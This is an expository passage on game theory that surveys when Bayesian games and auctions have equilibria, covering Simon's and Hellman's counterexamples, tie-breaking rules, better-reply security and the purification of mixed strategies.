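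The game does have equilibria. Each cell contains only countably many observations, so Simon approximates the game on a cell by finite games, applies Nash's theorem to them and takes a limit. An equilibrium of the whole game then requires choosing one equilibrium from each of uncountably many cells. The axiom of choice guarantees that these choices can be made, but no measurable rule makes them. Simon concludes that the existence of equilibrium is here as much a philosophical issue as a mathematical one.

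### What a measure cannot describe

A distributional strategy cannot represent any of these equilibria, because it must assign a probability to the event that player 1's observation lies in $O$ and player 1 plays $L$. This event has no probability if the observations at which player 1 plays $L$ form a non-measurable set. Conversely, splitting a distributional strategy into its marginal and a conditional rule always gives a measurable rule.

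Simon's game therefore has no equilibrium in distributional strategies, once we deal with null sets. Such an equilibrium allows mistakes on a set of observations with probability zero, while the four steps assume optimal play everywhere. Simon handles this difference with an argument of Jean-François Mertens. He starts with the null set of mistakes and repeatedly adds all observations whose holders give the current set positive probability. The resulting set is still null and consists of whole cells. Replacing the behaviour in these cells with equilibria of the cells would give a measurable equilibrium without mistakes, which the four steps rule out.

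Hellman and Levy argue against counting non-measurable equilibria as solutions. They add another player, whose payoff is an average over the other players' actions. If the others play a non-measurable equilibrium, this average is undefined, so the enlarged game has no equilibrium at all.

### Hellman's two players

Simon's game has epsilon-equilibria for every positive epsilon, as Simon told Ziv Hellman. Hellman constructed a game without them in *A Game with No Bayesian Approximate Equilibria* (2012; journal version 2014), where two players, E and O, each choose $U$ or $D$.

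Hellman's information structure amounts to the following lottery. Chance draws a number $n$, which is 1 with probability 1/2, 2 with probability 1/4 and so on, and an endless sequence $x_0,x_1,x_2,\dots$ of fair tosses, each 1 or −1. If $n$ is odd, player O sees $n$ and the whole sequence, while player E sees $n+1$ and the sequence without its first toss. If $n$ is even, they swap roles. Neither player is told who has the whole sequence. A player who sees a number above 1 has it with probability 1/3.

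Only the player with the whole sequence earns anything, so everyone may as well act as if they had it. That player's payoffs are:

| | other plays $U$ | other plays $D$ |
|---|---|---|
| **$x_0=1$**, play $U$ | 1 | 0 |
| **$x_0=1$**, play $D$ | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| **$x_0=-1$**, play $U$ | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| **$x_0=-1$**, play $D$ | 1 | 0 |

If the other player's action is predictable, it is best to copy it when $x_0=1$ and to do the opposite when $x_0=-1$.

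Suppose there were a measurable equilibrium. A player randomises only when indifferent, which requires the other to play $U$ with probability exactly 0.3 if $x_0=1$ and 0.7 if $x_0=-1$. Each shortened sequence comes from two full ones that differ in the first toss, so at most one of them can meet its requirement. The probability of randomising at number $n$ is therefore at most half the probability at $n+1$, a quarter of the probability at $n+2$, and so on, so it is zero.

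Almost everyone therefore plays a definite action. Write $g=1$ for $U$ and $g=-1$ for $D$. Copying or opposing means that

$$g(n;\,x_0,x_1,\dots)=x_0\,g(n+1;\,x_1,x_2,\dots)=x_0x_1\cdots x_{k-1}\,g(n+k;\,x_k,x_{k+1},\dots).$$

The last factor changes sign with $x_k$, so someone who knows only the first $k$ tosses must give $U$ a probability of exactly 1/2, however large $k$ is. This contradicts measurability, because enough initial tosses nearly determine any measurable function of the sequence.

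The argument still works if small mistakes are allowed, because the exact values 0.3 and 0.7 become narrow bands that do not overlap. Hellman gives the result for mistakes of less than 1/100.

### Confining the mistakes to rare observations

This failure concerns interim epsilon-equilibrium, in which no player can gain more than epsilon by deviating after seeing their observation. Hellman and Levy (2021), in *Equilibria existence in Bayesian games*, point out that the same game has ex-ante epsilon-equilibria for every epsilon.

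We can build a measurable ex-ante approximate equilibrium by having every player whose sequence begins with twenty 1s play $U$, whatever the other does. Almost every sequence contains such a run somewhere, and everyone else works backwards from the first one, copying or opposing at each toss. Only players at the start of a run can be making a mistake, and each loses at most 0.3 by it. Such observations have probability $2^{-20}$, so the ex-ante loss is less than one in a million. Simon and Tomkowicz (2017), in *A Bayesian Game without ǫ-equilibria*, describe these rare observations as a firewall that absorbs the problems of measurability.

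As the required run gets longer, the loss tends to zero, and the distributional strategies converge weakly to a coin toss that ignores the observation. Payoffs jump in the limit, as they did with the binary digits. The player with the whole sequence earns about 0.75 before the limit but only 0.5 in the limit, where both players toss coins. The limit is also not an equilibrium, since a player with $x_0=1$ would get 0.5 from $U$ and only 0.3 from $D$.

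Simon and Tomkowicz constructed a three-player game in which no firewall works. It has no measurable ex-ante 1/1000-equilibrium. In Hellman's game the right action depends on one other observation, and in theirs it depends on two, each with its own independent tosses. Suppose observations are grouped by their first few tosses, and let $q$ be the share of the less common action in a group, averaged over all groups. For measurable strategies, $q$ must tend to zero as the groups get finer. Along Hellman's chain, a small share of mistakes at each step can gradually reduce $q$ to zero. With two independent branches, a share $q$ becomes at least $2q(1-q)-\tfrac{1}{125}$ at the next step, so a value near 1/2 never falls below 1/3.

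Hellman and Levy's earlier paper on a continuum of states gives a criterion for games in which each player always considers only finitely many states possible. A measurable equilibrium always exists if some measurable function gives two states the same label exactly when they are in the same cell. Players can then look up the label and follow an equilibrium fixed for it. If no such function exists, some choice of beliefs and payoffs with the same cells gives a game without a measurable equilibrium. Their 2021 paper covers the next case, in which a measurable one-to-one map arranges the states of each cell in order, like the integers. These games always have ex-ante epsilon-equilibria. Hellman and Levy conjecture that this guarantee does not extend to the next level of complexity.

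### Nested information

Players' reasoning about each other's reasoning stops early if they can be ranked by what they know. Information is nested if player 1 knows everything that player 2 knows, player 2 knows everything that player 3 knows, and so on. Jacobovic and Solan's examples include the ranks of an army and insiders who manipulate a market. Two players who see the same number also have nested information, so the condition covers some games without a density.

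Jacobovic and Solan prove that every game with nested information, compact action sets and payoffs continuous in actions has an ex-ante epsilon-equilibrium for every positive epsilon. With finitely many actions and possible payoffs, it has an interim one. For two players and finitely many possible payoff tables, the proof goes as follows:

1. Round player 1's beliefs about the payoff table to the nearest entry on a finite list.
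2. Round player 2's beliefs about two things together, the payoff table and player 1's rounded belief.
3. Stop, because player 1 already knows player 2's rounded belief. A third round would add nothing.
4. Let the players condition only on these rounded beliefs. The game is now finite, so Nash's theorem gives an equilibrium.

If the rounding changes probabilities by less than $\delta$ in total and payoffs are at most $M$ in absolute value, no player can gain more than $\delta M$ times the number of action combinations by using their full information. For two players with two actions each and payoffs between −1 and 1, this bound is $4\delta$, so rounding to within 0.0025 gives a 0.01-equilibrium.

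It is not known whether exact equilibria exist with three or more players, even when two players see the same number drawn uniformly from $[0,1]$, the third sees nothing, and there are finitely many actions. Taking the limit of epsilon-equilibria as epsilon tends to zero may not give an equilibrium, because the two informed players might coordinate on ever finer digits of the number, as in the matching game. The limit would then not correspond to any pair of separate strategies.

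### Players whose beliefs do not fit together

Kojevnikov and Song keep a version of the density condition and give up the common prior. At each observation $o_i$, player $i$ has a belief about the others' observations and about anything relevant that nobody observes. Their condition, absolute continuity of beliefs, requires a product measure $\nu$, with one factor for each player and one for the unobserved part, that dominates all these beliefs. That is, any event with probability zero under $\nu$ must have probability zero under every player's belief at every observation.

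Their Gaussian example has two players whose observations are real numbers. A player $i$ who observes $o_i$ believes that the other's observation is normal with mean $r\,o_i$ and variance $\sigma_i^2$, where $r$ lies between 0 and 1. If both beliefs came from one prior, then

$$\phi_1(o_1)\,f_1(o_2\,|\,o_1)=\phi_2(o_2)\,f_2(o_1\,|\,o_2),$$

where the $\phi_i$ are the marginal densities and the $f_i$ the beliefs. After taking logarithms, the only terms that involve both observations are $r\,o_1o_2/\sigma_1^2$ on the left and $r\,o_1o_2/\sigma_2^2$ on the right. They are equal only if $\sigma_1^2=\sigma_2^2$, so players who disagree about the variance have no common prior. Every normal distribution has a positive density relative to every other, however, so a product of standard normals dominates all the beliefs.

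To find an equilibrium, Kojevnikov and Song build a surrogate game. Chance draws the observations independently from $\nu$, and player $i$'s payoff becomes $u_i$ times the density of $i$'s belief relative to $\nu$. Suppose $r=0.5$, $\sigma_1=1$ and $\sigma_2=2$, and the observations are $o_1=2$ and $o_2=1$. The densities multiply player 1's payoffs by about 1.65 and player 2's by about 2.79. With a common prior, both players could have the same weight. Because observations in the surrogate game are independent, Balder's theorem guarantees an equilibrium whenever payoffs are continuous in actions.

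This equilibrium may contain mistakes at observations that have probability zero under $\nu$. We could ignore them under a common prior, but here the analyst chooses $\nu$ arbitrarily, and no shared distribution exists that would make an observation negligible. Kojevnikov and Song therefore require a best response at every observation. We can meet this requirement by replacing every suboptimal action with a best response. This changes actions only on a $\nu$-null set, to which every other player assigns probability zero at every observation, so nobody else's expected payoff changes and the result is an equilibrium at every observation.

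The condition holds whenever there are countably many observations, since $\nu$ can give each one positive probability. It fails in Hellman's game, where a player is sure that the other player holds one of three sequences. A dominating $\nu$ would have to give positive probability to each of uncountably many sequences, which no probability measure can do.

### When a signal depends on an earlier move

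If players move in turn, their own choices can create the kind of correlation that caused the trouble above. Greinecker and colleagues show this with a variant of matching pennies. Ann chooses a number $a_1$ in $[0,1]$ while Bob chooses $b$, which is 0 or 1. Ann then sees the product $a_1b$ and chooses $a_2$, also 0 or 1. Her payoff is $-a_1$ if $a_2=b$ and $-a_1-1$ otherwise. Bob's payoff is 1 if $a_2\neq b$ and 0 otherwise.

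Any positive $a_1$ reveals Bob's choice, so Ann can match it and lose only $a_1$. A smaller positive number would always reduce her loss, so she cannot choose a positive number in equilibrium. If she chooses 0, she learns nothing, and Bob can make her lose at least 1/2 on average by tossing a coin. She would then do better with $a_1=0.1$, so the game has no Nash equilibrium.

Suppose Bob tosses a coin while Ann plays $a_1=1/n$ and copies him. As $n$ grows, the distributions over complete plays converge weakly to one in which $a_1=0$ and Ann still always matches Bob. No strategies produce this distribution, because with $a_1=0$ she sees 0 whatever Bob does. The set of feasible distributions over plays is therefore not closed, and the limit of distributions produced by good strategies may not be produced by any strategies.

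Adding noise to the signal removes the problem. Suppose Ann sees $a_1b$ plus a standard normal error. If Bob chooses $b$ by tossing a coin, she guesses it correctly with probability $\Phi(a_1/2)$, where $\Phi$ is the normal distribution function. Choosing $a_1=0.1$ raises her chance from 0.50 to only 0.52, which does not make up for the payoff she loses by choosing it. Choosing $a_1=0$ and guessing at random is now a best response for Ann, and tossing a coin is a best response for Bob.

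### Strategic measures

Greinecker and colleagues turn this into a general condition. Each signal must have a fixed reference distribution $\mu$ such that the signal's true distribution after any history $h$ has a density $g(h,s)$ relative to $\mu$. The density must be continuous in past actions and stay below a function of $s$ with a finite average. A player's strategic measure is the joint distribution that the player's signals and actions would have if each signal were drawn from its $\mu$, independently of everything before it.

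In one of their examples, Ann chooses $L$ or $R$, and Bob sees a signal, $l$ or $r$, that is correct with probability $c$. Let $\mu$ give each signal probability 1/2. Then $g$ is $2c$ for a correct signal and $2(1-c)$ for a wrong one. Bob's strategic measure $m_B$ is a 2 × 2 matrix whose rows, one for each signal, sum to 1/2. The probability of a play is

$$m_A(a_1)\;g(a_1,s)\;m_B(s,a_2).$$

If $c=0.9$, Ann plays $L$ with probability 0.6 and Bob always follows his signal, then Ann's action, the signal and Bob's action are all "left" with probability $0.6\times1.8\times0.5=0.54$. This equals $0.6\times0.9$, the probability that Ann plays $L$ and the signal is correct. The rows of Bob's matrix do not depend on what Ann does, although the signals he sees do. As with correlated observations, we can move $g$ into the payoffs and treat the signals as uninformative.

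A player who moves several times has one joint distribution for all their signals and actions. Each new signal must be independent of the player's earlier signals and actions, which stops the player from basing an action on a signal that has not arrived. Payoffs are also linear in the joint distribution. Suppose a player wins by continuing twice, and continues with probability $p$ and then, if still in the game, with probability $q$. The strategies $(p,q)=(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ never win, but their average $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$ wins a quarter of the time. The average of the two joint distributions never wins, as linearity requires.

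Under these conditions, each player's strategic measures form a compact convex set and payoffs are continuous, so the fixed-point argument gives a Nash equilibrium, even with infinitely many periods. A strategic measure does not determine what a player would do after an action of their own that they never take. Sequential equilibrium requires this information because play must be good from every point of the game onwards. Greinecker and colleagues obtain it by forcing players to experiment. In the $n$-th version of the game, each player must try all available actions with small probabilities, which shrink by a factor of $n$ from each period to the next. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1, the experiments still to come lower a player's payoff by at most $1/n$ at any point that matters. A sequential equilibrium is a limit of such strategy profiles as $n$ grows.

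They apply this to two firms that choose quantities in turn, where the second firm sees the first firm's quantity with a small bounded error. Giovanni Maggi showed in 1999 that in any pure Nash equilibrium of this model the leader produces what it would if both firms moved at once, so moving first brings no advantage. But in every sequential equilibrium, the leader earns nearly the full profit of a first mover if the error is small enough. By Maggi's result, these equilibria involve randomisation.

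The condition rules out a continuum of actions that later players see exactly. Each such action would need its own positive probability under $\mu$, but $\mu$ can give positive probability to only countably many actions.

Ambrus and Kolb let later players see earlier actions exactly, but they require that players with private signals move only in the first stage and that later players choose from finite sets. In a later player's measure, the marginal on earlier actions is fixed, whatever the earlier players actually do. Under this marginal the actions are independent, with a standard normal distribution for each action by a player with private signals and a uniform distribution for each action from a finite set.

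Such a measure can leave the reply to a particular action unspecified, as it did for the public bid of 0.6. Ambrus and Kolb therefore exclude strategies in which an informed player puts positive probability on a set of actions of length zero. In that auction, a first bidder with a uniformly distributed value may bid half of it, but may not bid 0.6 at every value above 0.9. They also assume that payoffs are continuous in the strategies, which Greinecker and colleagues derive from the noise in the signals.

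## Tied bids and other jumps in payoffs

The priors in Simon's and Hellman's games violate an assumption of Milgrom and Weber's theorem. Auctions usually satisfy that assumption, but with a continuum of legal bids they violate another, that payoffs change continuously with actions. A bidder who raises a bid just past a rival's goes abruptly from losing to winning.

### Bids that meet in the limit

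Suppose two bidders in a first-price auction have independent values, uniform on $[0,1]$, and may bid any number in $[0,1]$. Bidder 2 always bids $1/4$ and bidder 1 always bids $1/4+1/k$, so bidder 1 wins for certain and earns $1/4-1/k$ on average. As $k$ grows, bidder 1's distributional strategies converge weakly to always bidding $1/4$. In the limit the bidders tie every time, and bidder 1 earns only $1/8$, half of the $1/4$ that the payoffs approach.

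The continuity proof fails at its first step, which replaces each action by nearby ones on a finite list, because two bids can be arbitrarily close and still have very different payoffs. A best response may also not exist. Against an opponent who always bids 1/4, a bidder with value 1 wants to bid as little above 1/4 as possible, but there is no smallest bid above 1/4. Neither problem arises when the list of legal bids is finite.

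Sometimes all the payoffs drop together. Olszewski and Siegel give an example with an all-pay auction, in which every bidder pays their own bid whether or not they win. Each of two bidders has value 1 or 3, independently and with equal probability. For some $a<b$, they bid as follows:

| | bidder 1 | bidder 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **value 1** | $a-1/n$ | $b-1/n$ |
| **value 3** | $b$ | $a$ |

Whenever the values differ, the bidder with value 3 bids $1/n$ more and wins. Leaving payments aside, bidder 1 gets 1.5 on average and bidder 2 gets 1. In the limit the bids tie exactly when the values differ, and a coin toss gives the prize to the other bidder half the time, so the averages fall to 1.25 and 0.75. The limit measures still have the right bids for each value, but they lose the $1/n$ gaps that gave the prize to the bidder with value 3.

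### An auction without an equilibrium

A jump in payoffs can leave an auction with no equilibrium. Olszewski and Siegel describe an example from a 1996 paper by Lebrun, a first-price auction in which a fair coin toss breaks ties, bidder 1's value is always 0, and bidder 2's value is uniform on $[0,1]$.

Suppose bidder 1 always bids 0. Bidder 2 then wins with any positive bid, and pays less with a smaller one. But a bid of 0 wins only half the time, so bidder 2 has no best response.

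Now suppose that bidder 1 sometimes bids above some $c>0$. Bidder 1 would lose money by winning with such a bid, so in equilibrium these bids must never win. Bidder 2 must therefore always bid at least $c$, and always wins. When bidder 2's value is below $c$, it loses money and would do better by bidding 0. So there is no equilibrium, in distributional strategies or any other kind.

With a finite list of bids $0,\delta,2\delta,\dots$, there is an equilibrium in which bidder 1 bids 0. Bidder 2 then earns $o/2$ from bidding 0 and $o-\delta$ from bidding $\delta$, and so bids $\delta$ when the value $o$ is above $2\delta$. For $\delta=0.01$, bidder 2 earns about 0.49 on average. As $\delta$ shrinks, the strategies converge to both bidders always bidding 0, which earns bidder 2 only 0.25 and isn't an equilibrium. Compactness still guarantees a limit, but because payoffs are discontinuous, the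 limit need not be an equilibrium.

### Tie-breaking as part of the solution

Lebrun's auction does have an equilibrium if bidder 2 wins all ties. Both bidders bid 0 and bidder 2 gets the object for nothing, which is nearly what happens in the auctions with small bid steps. Drawing on cases like this, Jackson, Simon and colleagues (2002) argue in *Communication and equilibrium in discontinuous games of incomplete information* that the model should leave the tie-breaking rule open, and that a solution should consist of a rule together with strategies that are best responses under it.

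A tie-breaking rule that depends only on the bids isn't always enough. Suppose each of two bidders observes a number $t_i$, uniform on $[0,1]$ and independent of the other's, and the object is worth $5+t_i-4t_j$ to bidder $i$. Bidder $i$ would like to win when $t_j$ is low and lose when it is high.

Jackson and colleagues originally asserted that this first-price auction has no equilibrium under any tie-breaking rule that does not depend on the observations. *Supplement to Corrigendum to “Communication and Equilibrium in Discontinuous Games”* (Jackson, Simon and colleagues, 2004) reports one that Andreas Blume found. Bidder 1 wins all ties, and bidder 2 always bids 3.5. Winning is then worth $3+t_1$ on average to bidder 1, who bids 3.5 if $t_1\ge\tfrac12$ and otherwise bids $3.5-\varepsilon t_1$ and loses. Bidder 2 gains by winning when $t_1<\tfrac12$. With a higher bid, bidder 2 would also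 win when $t_1\ge\tfrac12$, but winning then is worth $2+t_2$ on average, less than the price.

The original argument assumed that bids could be taken to rise with observations, but in Blume's equilibrium bidder 1's bids first fall. The claim that no equilibrium exists remains true for rules that give both bidders a chance of winning a tie. To restore it for every rule that ignores observations, Jackson and colleagues changed the auction slightly. With a probability below 1/200 there are two objects, and each bidder gets one free if their bid exceeds a random number between 0 and 6. The proof then goes as follows.

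1. Raising a bid now always raises the chance of winning something. If a higher bid is at least as good for one observation, it is strictly better for any higher observation, so bids do rise with observations.
2. Both bidders have the same lowest bid $b$, since a bidder whose lowest bid was below the other's could raise it a little to improve the chance of a free object. This bid is below 4.75, or somebody would lose money on average. Both bidders must make it with positive probability. Otherwise a rival with a low observation could gain by bidding more and beating only opponents with low observations.
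3. If both can win a tie at $b$, take two observations at which bidder 1 bids $b$. The lower one must be willing to win ties, or it would bid slightly less. The higher one then strictly wants to win them, and would bid slightly more.
4. So one bidder, say bidder 1, wins every tie at $b$. It follows that bidder 2 bids $b$ whatever they observe, because any higher bid could be shaded towards $b$ at little cost. Winning is then worth about 3 to bidder 1 when $t_1$ is near 0, so $b$ is at most 3. But then bidder 2 would gain by bidding slightly more than $b$ and winning the ties.

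In the auction with one object, suppose again that bids must be multiples of a small $\delta$, with 3.5 among them. It is then an equilibrium for both bidders to bid 3.5 when their observation is below a cutoff near 1/2, and $3.5+\delta$ when it is above. As $\delta$ shrinks, the two bids merge. In the limit everyone bids 3.5, and the bids no longer reveal whose observation is above the cutoff. If a fair coin broke the tie, a bidder with observation $t$ would get an average payoff of $\tfrac12(t-\tfrac12)$. This is negative when $t<\tfrac12$, so a bidder with such an observation would rather lose.

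The bidders can restore the lost difference by reporting it. Let each bid 3.5 and also report "low" or "high", according to whether their observation is below 1/2. In a tie a high report beats a low one, and a coin decides between equal reports. Since $t_j$ averages 1/4 for a low opponent and 3/4 for a high one, the expected payoffs are

$$\text{low: }\tfrac14\big(t+\tfrac12\big),\qquad \text{high: }\tfrac12\big(t+\tfrac12\big)+\tfrac14\big(t-\tfrac32\big)=\tfrac34t-\tfrac18.$$

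These payoffs are equal at $t=\tfrac12$, and "high" is better above it, so honest reports are optimal. Bidding less than 3.5 earns 0, and bidding more wins every time but earns less than $t-\tfrac12$, so neither is an improvement. Two slightly different bids could not replace the reports, because a bidder would want to bid between them, beating the low opponents and losing to the high ones.

Jackson and colleagues prove that a solution always exists in their class of games once players can report their observations and have no reason to lie. Their proof takes limits of approximating solutions, so the tie-breaking rules must converge along with the strategies. A rule is a function of reports and actions, and such functions can oscillate as the bids in the strip auction did. The proof therefore multiplies the rule by the measure that describes the rivals' reports and actions. If reports are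 honest, that measure is the product of the rivals' distributional strategies. The measures multiplied by the rules have limits, from which the proof obtains the limiting rule. Erik Balder pointed out that one assertion used to show that these limits exist was far from obvious, and the supplement contains a fuller proof.

### When the rule stops mattering

With private values, a bidder's gain from winning does not depend on whom they beat. A bidder who ties at $b$ with a value above $b$ would rather win for certain, and can do so by bidding slightly more. A bidder with a value below $b$ would rather lose. If the distribution of values is atomless, a value of exactly $b$ has probability zero. So ties that the tie-breaking rule could decide shouldn't occur with positive probability in equilibrium, and if they don't, every tie-breaking rule gives the same payoffs.

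Jackson and Swinkels (2005), in *Existence of Equilibrium in Single and Double Private Value Auctions*, prove that equilibria in distributional strategies exist for a wide class of such auctions, and that the set of equilibria is the same under every tie-breaking rule. An equilibrium found with a convenient rule, even one that uses reports, is therefore also an equilibrium when a coin toss breaks ties. Lebrun's auction also has private values, but bidder 1's value has an atom at 0, and whether an equilibrium exists there depends on the tie-breaking rule.

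The class covers all the standard pricing rules and allows reserve prices, entry costs and bidders who want several units. In such auctions we may not know whether bids rise with values, or even what a higher value means when a bidder has a different value for each unit. A proof based on increasing bid functions would need to answer both questions first. Distributional strategies let Jackson and Swinkels look for an equilibrium without restricting the form of the bidding strategies.

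They also gave the first general existence result for double auctions, where both buyers and sellers name prices. Existence alone is not very informative there, because nobody can gain by deviating alone if every buyer bids 0 and every seller asks for more than anyone would pay. The more useful result is that trade occurs with positive probability in some equilibria. De Castro (2006) corrects that theorem in *Corrigendum to “Existence of Equilibrium in Single and Double Private Value Actions”*.

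Assuming private values can affect whether an equilibrium exists. In Jackson's (2005) simple example of second-price and English auctions, the object's worth has a private part and a common part, and bidders have private information about both. An equilibrium exists only when values are purely private or purely common.

Govindan and Wilson's *Existence of Equilibria in Private-Value Auctions* also proves existence for private values in behavioural strategies. They first study a modified first-price auction in which every highest bidder gets a copy of the object, which removes the difficulty with ties. They assume only that the values have a joint density that is positive and continuous on a hypercube. Lebrun's auction shows why some such assumption is necessary, because there it is an equilibrium for both bidders to bid 0 with copies, but not with a single object. In a companion paper, *Existence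 of Equilibria in All-Pay Auctions*, the equilibrium bid distributions are atomless, so the tie-breaking rule again has no effect.

### Breaking a tie in one's own favour

An equilibrium can also exist under the original rule, despite the jumps. In 1999 Philip Reny gave a sufficient condition called better-reply security. It concerns any profile $\sigma^*$ that is not an equilibrium and any list of payoffs $u^*$ that the players' payoffs approach along some sequence of profiles converging to $\sigma^*$. For each such pair, some player $i$ must have a strategy that earns more than $u_i^*$, by a fixed margin, against every profile of the others close to $\sigma^*_{-i}$. Reny's theorem says that a game with this property has an equilibrium if the strategy sets are compact and convex, payoffs are bounded, and each player's payoff is quasiconcave in their own strategy, as a linear payoff is.

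Lebrun's auction fails the test when both bidders always bid 0. If bidder 2's bids approach 0 from above, the payoffs approach 0 for bidder 1 and 1/2 for bidder 2. No strategy earns either bidder more than that, yet both bidding 0 isn't an equilibrium.

Distributional strategies supply the compactness, convexity and linearity, as they did in the original proof. Olszewski and Siegel use them for this reason and because every equilibrium in distributional strategies gives one in behavioural strategies. Better-reply security must still be checked, which is hard to do directly because it concerns limits of payoffs over an infinite-dimensional set of strategies. Researchers proving existence theorems of this kind therefore try to replace it with conditions on the payoffs themselves.

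Carbonell-Nicolau and McLean use two conditions to show that an equilibrium exists. The first, payoff security, requires that each player can nearly keep their payoff when the others' strategies change slightly. The second requires that the sum of payoffs does not drop suddenly at the limit of a sequence of strategies. They find properties of the payoff functions that guarantee both conditions in the game with distributional strategies, and apply them to first-price auctions with a common value.

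In the all-pay example, both payoffs drop in the limit and so does their sum. Olszewski and Siegel's condition, improving deviations, covers this case by comparing two sums:

- the most the players could obtain together if bids and observations all changed slightly at once;
- the total of what each could obtain by breaking ties in their own favour while everyone else stayed put.

Wherever payoffs jump, the total of what players could get by each making a small change alone must be larger than the total they could get by making small changes together. In the all-pay example, small simultaneous changes can at best give each tied prize to the bidder with value 3, for a total of 2.5. By bidding slightly more while the other's bids stay fixed, bidder 1 could get 1.75 and bidder 2 could get 1.25, for a total of 3. The payments are nearly the same in both cases, and the second total is larger because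 it counts the same tied prize for both bidders.

To see why this gives better-reply security, let $\sigma^*$ be a profile at which payoffs jump, and let $u^*$ be limiting payoffs there. The sum of the $u_i^*$ is at most the first total, and therefore less than the second total, so at least one player can get more than $u_i^*$ by unilaterally breaking ties. For this gain to persist under small changes in the others' strategies, the new bids must avoid every amount that a rival bids with positive probability. There are only countably many such amounts, so a suitable bid exists nearby. The deviation moves probability in the player's measure only between bids for the same observation, so it preserves the marginal condition.

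The result covers contests with several prizes whose values may depend on everyone's observations. It requires that the observations be independent and that the lowest possible observation, at which a player finds all prizes equally attractive, have probability zero. The second condition excludes the all-pay version of Lebrun's auction, where bidder 1 must bid 0 and bidder 2 again has no best response.

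It also covers first-price auctions in which the object is worth the same to everyone and each bidder has partial information about its value. Suppose it is worth $0.4(x_1+x_2)$, where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are the bidders' independent observations. At a tie of 0.3, a bidder with $x_1=0.5$ gains by winning if $x_2$ is above 0.25 and loses otherwise. Carbonell-Nicolau and McLean's conditions exclude auctions like this, in which whether a bidder gains by winning a tie depends on the others' observations. Olszewski and Siegel let each bidder raise or lower their bid according to the average gain from winning, given the rivals' strategies. The payoffs add up to the common value minus the highest bid whoever wins, so their sum doesn't jump. The inequality is strict whenever a bidder gains by leaving a tie.

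Averages also matter when firms choose locations. Suppose customers are spread evenly along $[0,1]$ and buy from the nearest firm, two firms are at 1/2, and a third is at 0 or 1 with equal probability. A firm at 1/2 serves 3/8 of the customers. If it moves slightly to the right, it serves 1/2 when the third firm is at 0 and 1/4 when it is at 1, so the average is still 3/8. The firm's payoff jumps for each position of the third firm, but not in expectation. Olszewski and Siegel therefore weaken their condition to count only jumps that remain after averaging, and show that an equilibrium exists when firms have private information about the cost of each location.

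First-price auctions with private values do not satisfy the condition. Suppose two bidders have known values 1 and 3 and both bid 1. If the second bidder wins the tie, the payoffs total 2. Acting alone, the second bidder can get only slightly less than 2, by bidding a little more, and the first can get at most 0, so the inequality fails. Better-reply security also fails, even though such auctions can have equilibria. For auctions in which observations are correlated and values depend on everyone's observations, Olszewski and Siegel described existence in 2023 as an open question, apart from special cases such as two bidders.

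## Getting back to pure strategies

The existence theorems so far allow equilibria in which players randomise, and a reader may doubt that people do. Hosoya and Yu (2021), in *On the Approximate Purification of Mixed Strategies*, point out that almost nobody seems to use a randomising device, and that the parties to a dispute would hardly accept a settlement that required each of them to use one. The usual reply is that private information can replace the device. If a bidder bids 0 at some values and 1 at others, a rival who can't see the value can't predict the bid.

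### Approximating any strategy by pure ones

Suppose a player's observations lie in $[0,1]$ and their distribution $F_i$ is atomless. Then every distributional strategy $\sigma_i$ is a weak limit of pure strategies. To construct the $m$-th pure strategy:

1. Choose a finite list of actions that comes within $1/m$ of every action, and round each action to one on the list.
2. Cut $[0,1]$ into $m$ intervals of equal length.
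3. In each interval $I$, the rounded strategy gives every listed action $a$ some probability $\sigma_i(I\times\{a\})$. Divide $I$ into consecutive pieces, one for each action, with exactly these probabilities. This is possible because, without atoms, the probability of a piece grows continuously as its right end moves.
4. Play each action on its own piece.

The pure strategy and the rounded one give every cell $I\times\{a\}$ the same probability. When $m$ is large, a continuous function $c(o,a)$ varies little within a cell, so its averages under the two strategies are close. Rounding also changes the average only slightly. Both errors vanish as $m$ grows, so the pure strategies converge weakly to the original strategy.

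For example, let the observation $t$ be uniform on $[0,1]$, and suppose a player takes some action with probability $t$. With two intervals, the probability that $t$ is in the lower half and the player takes the action is 1/8, and the corresponding probability for the upper half is 3/8. In the pure strategy, the player therefore takes the action on $[0,\tfrac18]$ and $[\tfrac12,\tfrac78]$. The total probability is 1/2, as before. The average of $t$ times the indicator of taking the action is 0.266, compared with 1/3 for the original strategy. With ten intervals it is 0.324.

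*Dense Sets of Joint Distributions Appearing in Filtration Enlargements* (Lacker, 2018) surveys the general result, which holds for atomless observations in any complete separable metric space. The pure strategies are also exactly the extreme points of the set of distributional strategies, those that are not mixtures of others. In the small auction these were the 27 corners, which were far apart, but with atomless observations the extreme points come arbitrarily close to every distributional strategy.

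When the distribution of types has an atom, a mixed strategy may have no pure strategy close to it. In the small auction, value 2 has probability 1/2, and a pure strategy must give all of it to one bid, so no pure strategy is close to tossing a coin between two bids. Weber traces the density theorem to "point-opening", a technique for treating auctions with atoms together with auctions whose signals are continuous. If the bidder with value 2 also observed an irrelevant number drawn from a continuous distribution, the single point would open into a continuum of types, and the bid could depend on that number.

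### Pure strategies that are nearly in equilibrium

Let $\sigma^*$ be an equilibrium from Milgrom and Weber's existence theorem, and let $\beta^m$ be profiles of pure strategies that converge to it. Write $V_i(\sigma_{-i})$ for the most that player $i$ can earn against $\sigma_{-i}$. Payoffs are continuous and the strategy sets are compact, so $V_i$ is continuous too. Player $i$'s utility loss therefore satisfies

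$$V_i(\beta^m_{-i})-U_i(\beta^m)\;\to\;V_i(\sigma^*_{-i})-U_i(\sigma^*)=0.$$

For any $\varepsilon>0$, a pure $\varepsilon$-equilibrium exists when $m$ is large enough. The third of the four main results in *Distributional Strategies for Games with Incomplete Information* is a theorem of this kind. The observations may be correlated, as long as the density condition holds.

The density is needed for continuity, but not always for replacing a mixed strategy with a pure one. In *Approximate Purification of Mixed Strategies*, Aumann and colleagues (1983) showed that under weak conditions on information, a player can replace any mixed strategy with a pure one with little effect on anybody's payoff, whatever the other players do. Their theorem covers finitely many actions, and Hosoya and Yu extend it to compact metric action sets. The extended theorem requires player $i$'s observation to be conditionally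 atomless, meaning that each single value of $o_i$ has probability zero even given all the other observations.

Suppose two players see the same public number and each also sees a private number, with all three drawn independently and uniformly. The prior has no density, but the private numbers make the condition hold.

Suppose player 1 wants to imitate a coin toss that ignores the observation. Player 1 can divide the observations into many small intervals and toss a coin for each in advance. A rival who sees $o_2$ faces an average of the results, weighted by the probability of each interval given $o_2$. If no interval has conditional probability above $\delta$, the variance of this average is at most $\delta/4$, so when $\delta$ is small, most lists of results give nearly the right frequency for nearly every $o_2$. Any such list is a pure strategy, because it assigns one action to each observation.

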